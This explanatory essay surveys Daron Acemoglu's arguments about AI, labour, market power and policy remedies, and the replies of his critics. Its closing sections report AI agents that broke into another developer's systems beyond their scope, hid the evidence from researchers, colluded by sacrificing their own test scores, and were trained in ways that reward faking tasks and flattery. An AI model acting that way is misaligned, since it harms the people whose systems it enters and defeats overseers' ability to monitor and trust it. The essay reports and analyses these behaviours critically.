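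They argue that generative AI takes more capital than textile factories or steel mills did, so most of the obvious opportunities had already gone to two companies then worth $2.4 trillion and $1.6 trillion. They also object that the companies build their models from everyone's data without paying for it. Acemoglu had complained in December 2021 that the data economy was "empowering companies against their customers, countries against their citizens", according to Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI’s Risks* (2021).

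Big Tech companies earn much of their income from advertising, so they profit from holding people's attention and learning more about them. In a 2024 policy brief, *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson write that businesses built on advertising don't encourage innovation that helps workers, citizens or anyone else "outside a small techno-elite". They cite research suggesting that many people use social media only because they fear missing out, and would prefer it not to exist.

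Control over information then becomes political power. Acemoglu and Johnson trace this link back to Mesopotamia, where most scribes were the sons of elite families. They fear AI will strengthen it by giving people a single answer with no easy way to check the sources. That complaint is now dated, because chatbots often provide links. The forces that once restrained big companies have also weakened. The US government can hardly "regulate anything larger than a kitten", members of Congress are afraid of upsetting donors, and unions have lost ground over 40 years of deregulation.

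Finally, the two economists say that the leading companies believe in "machine intelligence", which means judging computers by whether they outperform people, as Google DeepMind's programs do at chess and Go. This belief, combined with the idea that a company exists to maximise short-term shareholder wealth, makes replacing people look like the best use of AI. Self-checkout tills, for example, annoy customers and do little to make the remaining staff more productive, but they give managers more power and let the shop fire workers.

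Some of these links are stronger than others. Advertising explains why a company builds an addictive feed, but not why anyone would automate bookkeeping. A company that sells AI subscriptions to employers has a more direct motive to promote automation, because a lower wage bill is an easy selling point. Shops installed self-checkout tills because they wanted them, not because Microsoft or Google made them do it. If employers are willing to pay for automation, more competition among AI companies might lead to even more of it.

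The claim about concentration has held up worst. In June 2023 Acemoglu and Johnson wrote that all competitors remained far behind the two leaders. In July 2026, when Cowen interviewed Acemoglu for Conversations with Tyler, Cowen pointed out that Anthropic was a trillion-dollar company and that many large American corporations used open models, often Chinese ones, which by some accounts were only nine months behind the best proprietary models. He asked why AI would centralise power in such a competitive market.

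Acemoglu was much less certain about this with Cowen than in the op-ed, and admitted that he goes back and forth. He put the chance that the companies building the big models won't capture most of the gains, because others can copy the models cheaply, at about 30%, a number he said he was "just making up". When Cowen asked why it wasn't 95%, Acemoglu pointed to the valuations of the AI companies and the rivalry between the US and China, which both suggest that people expect the winner to take all. But investors often expect monopolies that never arrive. In his 30% scenario, the profits might also go to chipmakers such as Nvidia, which would still leave power concentrated.

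### The remedies

Acemoglu has added remedies over the years without dropping many.

| Remedy | What it is meant to change | When he proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | The leading companies' size and their hold over research | October 2020, as insufficient alone; again in February 2026 |
| Public support for other kinds of technology | Which projects are worth a developer's while | October 2020, in general terms; grants and prizes in February 2026 |
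| Ownership of data | Who gets something in return when companies train AI | June 2023; extended to workers' expertise in February 2026 |
| Corporate tax rates that rise with profits | The advantage of staying large | June 2023 |
| Equal taxation of labour and equipment | An employer's choice between a worker and a machine | 2023, in a policy programme with Johnson and the MIT economist David Autor; again in February 2026 |
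| Digital advertising tax | Dependence on holding people's attention | 2023, in *Power and Progress*; again in March 2024, in an article of its own |

A hypothetical example illustrates the case for taxing labour and equipment equally. Suppose a worker and a machine can do the same job for a year, and the government taxes labour at 20% and equipment at 5%.

| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $50,000 | $54,000 |
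| Cost with unequal taxes (20% and 5%) | $60,000 | $56,700 |
| Cost with equal taxes (12% each) | $56,000 | $60,480 |

With unequal taxes, the employer saves $3,300 by buying the machine, even though it costs $4,000 more than the worker before tax. At these rates, employers would choose any machine that costs up to about 14% more than the worker before tax. Equal rates remove that distortion without requiring officials to decide which machines are good for workers.

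But the reform would stop less automation than Acemoglu might like. The expensive software in the earlier call-centre example costs $950,000 and replaces $1 million of wages, so the company would still buy it under equal taxes. There is also a reasonable argument for taxing equipment lightly, since investment makes many workers more productive and can raise their pay.

In August 2026 Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that the way capital gains are taxed compared with wages also needs another look. This separate reform would take more from people who own shares, but would do little to change the cost of a machine relative to a worker.

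The digital advertising tax is aimed at the business model of selling online ads. Acemoglu and Johnson recommended it in *Power and Progress* in 2023 and devoted an article to it in the Network Law Review in March 2024. According to MIT Sloan, the rate would be a flat 50% once a company's annual revenue from digital advertising passes $500 million. The world market was about $600 billion in 2024, and Alphabet was expected to receive 42% of it and Meta 23%. A 50% tax on all of that revenue would have cost Alphabet roughly $126 billion and Meta $69 billion, though no single government could collect it worldwide.

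Because the tax is on revenue, not profit, a company whose costs exceeded half of its advertising income would lose money on advertising unless it could raise prices. So the tax is meant to push companies out of the advertising business. Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?* describes a similar plan by the economist Paul Romer, who wants companies to move to subscriptions and prefers taxing revenue because companies can shift their income to low-tax countries. Subscriptions would weaken the incentive to keep people scrolling. But they would also make poorer users pay for services they now get free, and an AI company funded by subscriptions can automate jobs just as readily.

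The graduated corporate tax in the 2023 op-ed is an indirect form of antitrust. If the rate were 20% on the first $10 billion of profit and 40% above that, a company earning $20 billion would pay $6 billion. Two companies earning $10 billion each would pay $4 billion between them, so shareholders would have a reason to demand a split. But the shareholders would choose where to split the company, so Alphabet could spin off YouTube and keep its whole search business, the subject of the 2020 lawsuit.

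Acemoglu and Johnson also want Congress to give individuals ownership rights over the data that companies use to build AI. One person's data is worth very little in a model trained on the writing of millions. If AI companies paid out $10 billion a year to a billion people, each would get $10 a year. Groups of people with rare knowledge could bargain for more, but the companies whose dominance worries the two economists could most easily afford the payments.

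The 2026 version of the idea is narrower and more promising. The Hamilton Project, the economic policy initiative that published *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, lists "expertise theft" among the things policy should discourage. The paper's abstract refers to intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. With that protection, an insurer that recorded its best claims handlers to train their replacement would presumably need their agreement, and they could ask a high price for it.

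In the same paper, Acemoglu and colleagues call for government grants, competitive prizes modelled on those of DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), formal ways for workers to have a say, and targeted investment in health care and education. They justify these measures by citing several market failures, including a "pervasive pro-automation ideology" and path dependence, the tendency of early investment in one technology to attract more. Grants and prizes are the most direct way to change what developers build, but someone has to choose who receives them.

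### Gans and Siegel

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, shares more of Acemoglu's outlook than most critics do. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, his response to *Power and Progress*, he agrees that the direction of technology is a choice. He finds it compelling that countries with stronger labour institutions chose differently and still have globally competitive businesses. He also worries that power is unevenly distributed.

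He disagrees with two of their assumptions, that AI won't raise productivity much for now and that the people who adopt it will take a short-term view of what workers contribute. He disputes the first by citing programmers whose productivity rose by as much as 50% with GitHub's Copilot, and adds that companies reorganise around AI only where the gain is large, because doing so is hard. He disputes the second with the book's own example of radiologists. AI experts had said that hospitals should stop training them, yet demand for radiologists has increased since 2016.

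The radiologists are a good example, because hospitals had ample opportunity to make the mistake that Acemoglu and Johnson fear. Gans's argument that companies adopt AI only for large gains is less convincing, because a company may gain from the tax system or from customers doing work that staff used to do, as at a self-checkout till. Gans also expected employment in remote customer service to start falling fairly quickly, but so far that forecast has been no more accurate than Acemoglu and Johnson's similar one.

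Laurence Siegel, research director at the CFA Institute Research Foundation, objects to the remedies more than to the diagnosis. In *The Folly of Trying to Control Technology*, published in Advisor Perspectives in May 2023, he accepts that governments helped to produce antibiotics and the internet. But he argues that restraining a technology is much harder, because if the incentives are right, someone in another country will develop it anyway. He adds that governments can do terrible damage by trying. Sri Lanka nearly caused a famine by banning synthetic fertilisers in 2021, and Siegel blames a worse famine in Zambia on its 2002 ban on genetically modified food.

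Siegel, whose advice is to "leave technology alone", also doubts that workers would gain much from a larger share of profits. US corporate profits after tax were 11% of GDP, against a long-term average of 7%. He calculates that giving workers the whole difference would amount to a one-time raise of roughly 7%.

The famines are evidence against bans, but none of the remedies in the table bans automation. Siegel's concession about antibiotics and the internet supports public funding for particular kinds of AI. His point about other countries does apply to the tax reforms, since a company that pays more for its machines at home may lose business to a foreign rival that doesn't. Governments could avoid some of this by lowering the tax on labour to match the tax on equipment, instead of raising the tax on equipment.

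### The Economist's attack and the replies

The harshest criticism came on 17 August 2026, when The Economist published "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing" alongside a hostile review of Acemoglu's new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’* reports that the article questioned the settler mortality data behind his best-known work on institutions, the treatment of the cotton gin and slavery in *Power and Progress*, and his 2024 forecast of small gains from AI. An anonymous economist accused him of building models to promote "previously tried and failed populist policies".

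Acemoglu called the article a "hit piece" and replied in a letter that The Economist published. The magazine had suggested that economists reveal their true opinion of him after a drink. According to Il Post's *L'"Economist" contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026), he jokingly asked whether it would print a letter claiming that most people, after a few drinks, tell him a subscription is no longer worth having. Yıldız's *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt* (2026) reports that he added that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, its own criticism was the unconvincing one.

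The economist Eran Yashiv defended Acemoglu in a Project Syndicate commentary that Dhaka Courier reprinted. Yashiv thinks the real target was Acemoglu's influence on AI policy, because the article turned to AI only at the end, with the remark that these academic disputes "could end up mattering a great deal". He notes that the chief executive of the magazine's largest shareholder sits on Meta's board, though he doesn't claim that the AI companies ordered the attack. Yashiv is right that anonymous remarks are poor evidence. But a suspicious motive doesn't make the criticism wrong, and weaknesses in a 2001 data set have little bearing on the case for or against taxing software.

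Alberto Garzón, a former Spanish government minister, wrote another defence for the American socialist magazine Jacobin on 26 August. In *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), he traces the quarrel to Acemoglu's wish to strengthen the working class, and says that The Economist calls this approach pessimistic and unspecific. Yet the caption under the article's photograph describes Acemoglu's proposals as "all too vague", so Jacobin and the free-market Economist both find them short on detail. That criticism is fair to the grants and prizes, whose value depends on picking the right projects, but not to the advertising tax, which comes with a rate and a threshold.

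### Can a government tell in advance which AI will help workers?

In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), Acemoglu assumes that the market is best placed to experiment and carry out innovations, but that it can systematically favour the wrong direction. He distinguishes correcting that direction from older industrial policy, in which governments were supposed to recognise promising sectors. The distinction is sensible, but governments would still need some way to recognise the right direction.

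Cowen asked him whether a regulator would inspect how each company uses AI and approve only the uses that help workers. "Absolutely not," Acemoglu answered. He said that cultivating pro-worker AI has to start with the aspirations of technology companies and entrepreneurs, with public policy in "a supporting role". This rules out case-by-case approval, but if profits and ideology push companies towards automation as strongly as the 2023 op-ed claims, a better vision for AI won't do much to stop them.

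In an article for the IMF's magazine (2023), Acemoglu contrasts software that helps car mechanics work more precisely with industrial robots that replace people. These extremes are easy to tell apart, but software that helps mechanics could also lead to job losses. If it makes ten mechanics 25% faster, eight can do the same repairs. As in the call centre, whether the other two lose their jobs depends on how many more customers come in, which nobody can tell from the software itself.

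AEI's *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* (2026) reports a harder problem raised by Gans. Acemoglu defines pro-worker technology as technology that makes human expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because not everyone has it. A tool that lets nurses interpret scans could raise nurses' pay and lower radiologists'. Officials could forecast both effects perfectly and still disagree about whether the tool was pro-worker.

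The comparison with renewable energy fails here. A solar panel generates electricity without burning fuel, so a government can subsidise it without knowing much about the owner. But employers can use the same language model to train new employees or to replace them, so its effect on workers depends on the employer.

For general-purpose models, then, the answer is no, at least not reliably. Equal taxation is the strongest of Acemoglu's remedies partly because it doesn't depend on the answer. Grants and prizes do depend on it, so they make most sense for narrow tools in hospitals and schools, where governments often pay for the work and can test a product before buying it widely. For example, a health service could try a diagnostic tool in 20 hospitals and see whether nurses take on more difficult cases and what happens to staffing and pay. The trial would still miss a radiologist who loses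 work in another town, and the hospitals might be using a different model by the time the results came in.

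## Does he think AI itself is dangerous?

In "The AI we should fear is already here", published in the Washington Post in July 2021, Acemoglu told readers to put aside the question of whether AI might do harm of its own accord. He mentioned warnings about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but answered that people should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". By this he meant lost jobs, damage to democratic debate, and surveillance such as China's monitoring of the Uyghurs. He wanted society to recognise these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

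Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) released as audio on 29 July. He summarizes the op-ed's argument in three steps: some people say AI might be dangerous in the future, but it is dangerous now, so it can't be dangerous in the future. He points out that nobody would accept this reasoning about the climate, since today's hurricanes and wildfires are no reason to dismiss a famine in 2100.

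Alexander's logic is right. If anything, trouble with weak systems is a reason to expect more trouble with strong ones. Acemoglu could have made the better argument that politicians have limited attention, so those who prepare for superintelligence will neglect surveillance. But he would then have to estimate how likely and how bad each danger is, and at most the argument would justify worrying less about superintelligence.

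Alexander goes too far when he says that the op-ed contains no argument against the fear. Acemoglu wrote that AI's abilities "do not involve anything close to true reasoning", and if that were so, superintelligence would probably be a long way off. Many people found his claim about reasoning plausible in 2021, but it is untenable now that AI models have proved VP ≠ VNP.

Alexander also checked the evidence for the present harms. Acemoglu had cited his own research to claim that firms that increase their use of AI by 1% cut hiring by about 1%. The paper does find that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs, but it finds "no discernible relationship" between AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. The op-ed therefore asked readers to stop worrying about a speculative danger and worry instead about one that barely showed up in Acemoglu's own data.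 Alexander accepts the point about surveillance but notes that electricity helps police states too. He thinks superintelligence is different because it would be a new kind of actor, whereas electricity only makes human wrongdoing more efficient.

### A threat to learning

Acemoglu was using much stronger language by 2025, but his main concern was still not rogue machines. In *Will We Squander the AI Opportunity?*, a Project Syndicate column of 19 February about the AI Action Summit in Paris, Acemoglu (2025) wrote that people have been solving problems and sharing what they learned for more than 200,000 years. AI could help them continue, "but the technology is developing in a different direction". MIT News quotes an undated Project Syndicate column, probably the same one, since it discusses the same choice about AI's direction. In that passage he calls AI "one of the gravest threats that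 humanity has ever faced". The risk, he writes, is "not only (or even mainly)" that superintelligent machines will rule over people. He fears that AI will weaken people's ability to learn, experiment, share knowledge and find meaning in what they do.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) turned part of this fear into a mathematical model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which the whole community shares, and knowledge of a person's own circumstances. Each makes the other more valuable. People who make an effort to learn about their own situation also add a little to the shared knowledge, but they have no reason to take that benefit to others into account. An AI agent that gives good personal advice reduces the value of making the effort, so people make less of it and the shared knowledge shrinks, which reduces the value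 of effort further.

The vegetable growers in an imaginary valley all face the same crop disease. Each grower's harvest is worth $100,000 times the share of facts about the disease that the growers collectively know, times the share of facts about her own field that she knows. Testing a field costs $20,000 a year. If everyone tests, the growers' collective knowledge of the disease stays at 80% of what there is to know. If nobody does, a fifth of that knowledge goes out of date each year.

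| | No AI | Modest AI adviser | Accurate AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grower's knowledge of her field without testing | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| The same with testing | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| What testing adds to the first harvest | $32,000 | $25,600 | $12,000 |
| Does she test? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Income after testing costs, year 1 | $44,000 | $45,600 | $56,000 |
| Year 3 | $44,000 | $45,600 | $35,800 |
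| Year 5 | $44,000 | $45,600 | $22,900 |

The accurate adviser helps the growers greatly in the first year. By the third year they are poorer than if they had never had it, although its advice about each field is as good as ever. Taking it away in the fourth year wouldn't help, because the growers would by then know only 41% of the facts about the disease, and testing would cost $20,000 but add only $16,400 to a harvest. The less accurate adviser does better in the long run because it leaves growers a reason to test.

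Acemoglu and colleagues find that if people are quick enough to cut back their effort to learn and the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, general knowledge eventually vanishes. Welfare is therefore highest at an intermediate level of accuracy, which they take as a reason to regulate what information AI gives. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help and make a collapse of knowledge less likely.

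The model shows that a collapse could happen, but not that one has begun. Its most doubtful assumption is that general knowledge comes from people's own efforts. AI produced the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which are also general knowledge. An AI adviser that could compare every field in the valley might understand the disease sooner than the growers would, though whether they benefited would depend on whether the company running it published its findings. It would also be hard to get people to accept middling accuracy. A patient won't want a worse diagnosis today so that medicine is still sound in twenty years, whereas hospitals could pool their results without making anyone's treatment worse.

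The idea that AI could destroy human knowledge is also in some tension with Acemoglu's forecast of small economic effects, since an AI that companies use for only 5% of work seems unlikely to do so much damage. Both can be true, because a student who lets a chatbot do all her thinking hardly affects productivity figures. But then the claim needs evidence about how much people learn, and the model includes none.

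### Distorted intelligence

In summer 2026, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI developer, and hide the evidence from human researchers, according to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026). Anthropic also had security breaches.

Acemoglu's first public response sounded similar to his views in 2021. In an interview published on 17 September, he said that the debate about an existential threat hides more immediate risks (Ramírez, 2026, *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*). Later that month he wrote a more interesting column for Project Syndicate, *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (Acemoglu, 2026), which the Oman Observer printed on 28 September. Social Europe republished it a week later under a blunter title, *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*.

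He begins with the industry's reaction. Safety researchers at both companies had resigned or "(finally!)" conceded that the race was irresponsible, and Demis Hassabis of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and even Musk had joined calls to slow it to a more deliberate pace. They were worried about misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals or rules people set for it. Acemoglu agrees that current models are misaligned, but asks "*Which* humans? *Whose* objectives?" The people who run AI companies have become vastly richer and more powerful, and their goals differ from those of American workers or people in the developing world. For example, an agent that helps an employer cut wages is aligned with the employer but not with its workers.

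He then separates this question from the "more urgent challenge" of preventing rogue superintelligence, and says that both matter. He had earlier told Washington Post readers to stop worrying about superintelligence, and now he ranks it as the more urgent of the two problems. Yet in the next paragraph he writes that nothing has convinced him that people will lose control of the models "if they are better trained and monitored". His conclusion depends heavily on that condition, since the breaches happened because the companies had not trained and monitored the models well enough.

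Acemoglu himself argues that the companies are producing a "distorted intelligence". They rely on reinforcement learning and reward models on crude measures such as user approval, time spent, the number of simple tasks completed and scores on standard tests. Suppose a company trains a coding agent on 100 tasks, ten of which are impossible. An honest agent can score at most 90, but one that fakes the impossible ten can score 100, so the training reinforces faking along with coding ability. Flattery can arise in the same way if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Acemoglu also lists cheating, concealment and confident wrong answers, and compares this approach to that of social media companies, which also pursued growth and a few metrics.

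He has evidence for this part of his argument. One of the OpenAI agents wrote in its reasoning log that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigation he cites, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that agents sometimes expressed ethical hesitation but that it very rarely limited what they did. Anthropic attributed its own breaches to recklessness, including a willingness to take "harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". This is what one would expect if he were right, though it doesn't prove that a particular reward caused a particular breach.

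The companies train the same model for coding, then for legal work, then for advanced mathematics, each time adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine all its behaviour. Acemoglu suspects that each round causes a kind of overfitting, in which the model gets good at the measure it is trained on in a way that makes it worse at other things. He acknowledges that this is a guess, because the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure. If he is right, he writes, the result is not a model racing towards superintelligence but "a brittle house of cards" that grows more likely to collapse as people demand more of it.

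Researchers could test this better than he suggests. They could take two copies of a model, retrain all of one for legal work, and give the other a separate legal application that leaves the model itself unchanged. If only the retrained copy then became less honest about medicine, that would be real evidence for his claim.

The past year's record doesn't fit the house of cards very well. Companies kept retraining their models, and the models became far better at real freelance projects, whereas general decay would have made them worse. The models could still have become less trustworthy at the same time, since a client who accepts a finished project learns little about what the model would do if a task were impossible.

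He has a better image for that possibility in a passage that Agenda Magasin's *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026) printed in Norwegian. He says that most people see the Hugging Face breach as a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. He sees a car with a fine engine but broken steering and brakes, and thinks people shouldn't drive it until it is roadworthy. This is a good description of agents whose behaviour hardly changed even when their logs recorded that an action was out of bounds. But either car would endanger pedestrians, and faulty brakes matter more the faster a car can go, so the image supports people who fear powerful AI as much as it supports Acemoglu.

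He proposes using simpler measures that are harder to game, and confining models to clearly defined fields such as legal work. Proof checkers could be one such measure, but few jobs have anything comparable. Simple measures can also be very easy to game. A call centre, for example, can mark a complaint "resolved" without resolving it. Confining models limits how far a problem spreads but doesn't address its cause. A model that only did legal work could still invent a precedent if a company rewarded it for convincing arguments.

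### Gans's reply

In early October Acemoglu posted seven questions about AI on Twitter, one a day. The first asked whether the problem was superintelligence or distorted intelligence. Gans answered all seven and collected the exchange. Gans likes the question about whose objectives count, because a person always chooses what a model is trained to pursue, and users may not notice the preferences built into it. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its model without any public convention.

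Gans rejects the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence. In philosopher Nick Bostrom's old thought experiment, a machine with enormous ability and a badly chosen goal destroys humanity to make paperclips. Such cases "are super AND distorted intelligence", Gans writes, and they have long been the main concern of AI safety research. This seems right, and it makes Acemoglu's diagnosis much less reassuring. Distortion explains why a capable system might do harm, but it is no reason to think that systems will stop becoming more capable.

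Gans also objects to the remedy, which he describes as walls around the use of AI in place of guardrails in training, and calls "basically anti-experimentation". If governments or companies had taken this approach from the start, he says, most people would never have heard of AI, and discovery would be left to a few. He acknowledges an interest, since he thinks a cautious regulator would forbid his own start-up. His summary leaves out the simpler measures, which would change how models are trained. But the rest of his objection bears on what Acemoglu most wants from AI, which is new tasks for workers. People often find such tasks by using a tool for something its makers never planned, so a model that refuses everything outside legal work won't help a paralegal invent a new job.

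Gans would rather deal with the risks after they appear. He is optimistic about this because people have learned to live with one another "with all their distortions".

Six weeks earlier, in a post of 30 August titled *It's worse*, Gans (2026) had sounded very different. He described himself as a long-standing optimist who had argued for waiting until there was evidence of harm and then really acting. After reading the analysis of the Hugging Face breach, he concluded that "we are at that moment" and that there were no good options. He was most disturbed that some agents had accepted worse results on their own tests to help the others. This is also hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's theory, because an agent that pursued only its own score would not have done so, although Gans suspected that something in the training had taught the agents to cooperate.

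His two positions don't strictly contradict each other. Acting once the evidence is in is one way to deal with risks after they appear, and he can want action without wanting barriers. But in October he doesn't say what the action should be, and his comparison with people is weak for the same reason that alarmed him in August. Societies manage difficult people because each is one person, who works slowly and fears punishment. A company can quickly start a thousand copies of the same agent, all with the same fault. Experiments are safest where mistakes stay small, so there is a good case for letting anyone try a chatbot on legal questions and a much weaker one for letting large groups of agents act unsupervised on outside computers.

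### Who should decide

Acemoglu's second question in the exchange was about democracy. People in the industry say that AI will transform jobs, science, politics and daily life, and many of them also say that it is too important and too risky to leave to anyone but experts. He finds the two claims hard to reconcile in a democratic society. His instinct is that if AI is even half as important as they say, its direction "is for democratic institutions to decide". He adds that relying too much on experts could be dangerous.

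He gives a fair account of the opposing case, which is that politics is too polarised to make good decisions, that most citizens don't understand AI well enough, that competition between companies and between the US and China will keep development on a useful course, and that the people in charge are enlightened enough to trust. He finds many parts of this unconvincing. He replies that societies can overcome polarisation, and that a big decision sometimes brings them together.

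The argument from competition is the weakest of the four, since the companies' own safety researchers called the race irresponsible over the summer. The argument about understanding is more serious, but it mixes up two kinds of question. Voters don't need to know how reinforcement learning works to decide whether an AI agent may refuse someone a pension, any more than they need to understand reactors to decide whether they want nuclear power. They do need specialists to find out why an agent cheats. Acemoglu's own distinction between the two meanings of alignment suggests that the public should choose the goals and engineers should make sure the models keep to them.

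Simon Johnson takes a similar view. He told Valdivieso (2026), in *El nobel de economía, Simon Johnson, advierte sobre la IA*, that people need more democratic control over the direction of technology. But he also said the big question was when AI would be able to replicate itself, which is much closer to the fears Acemoglu dismissed in 2021.

Democratic control would not necessarily produce the AI that either of them wants. Voters are also customers, and might well prefer cheap automated services to expensive ones that keep people in work. When Acemoglu asks whose objectives AI should serve, he mentions people in the developing world. They cannot vote in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, so even a Congress with full control of the technology would leave open whether AI should serve their objectives.
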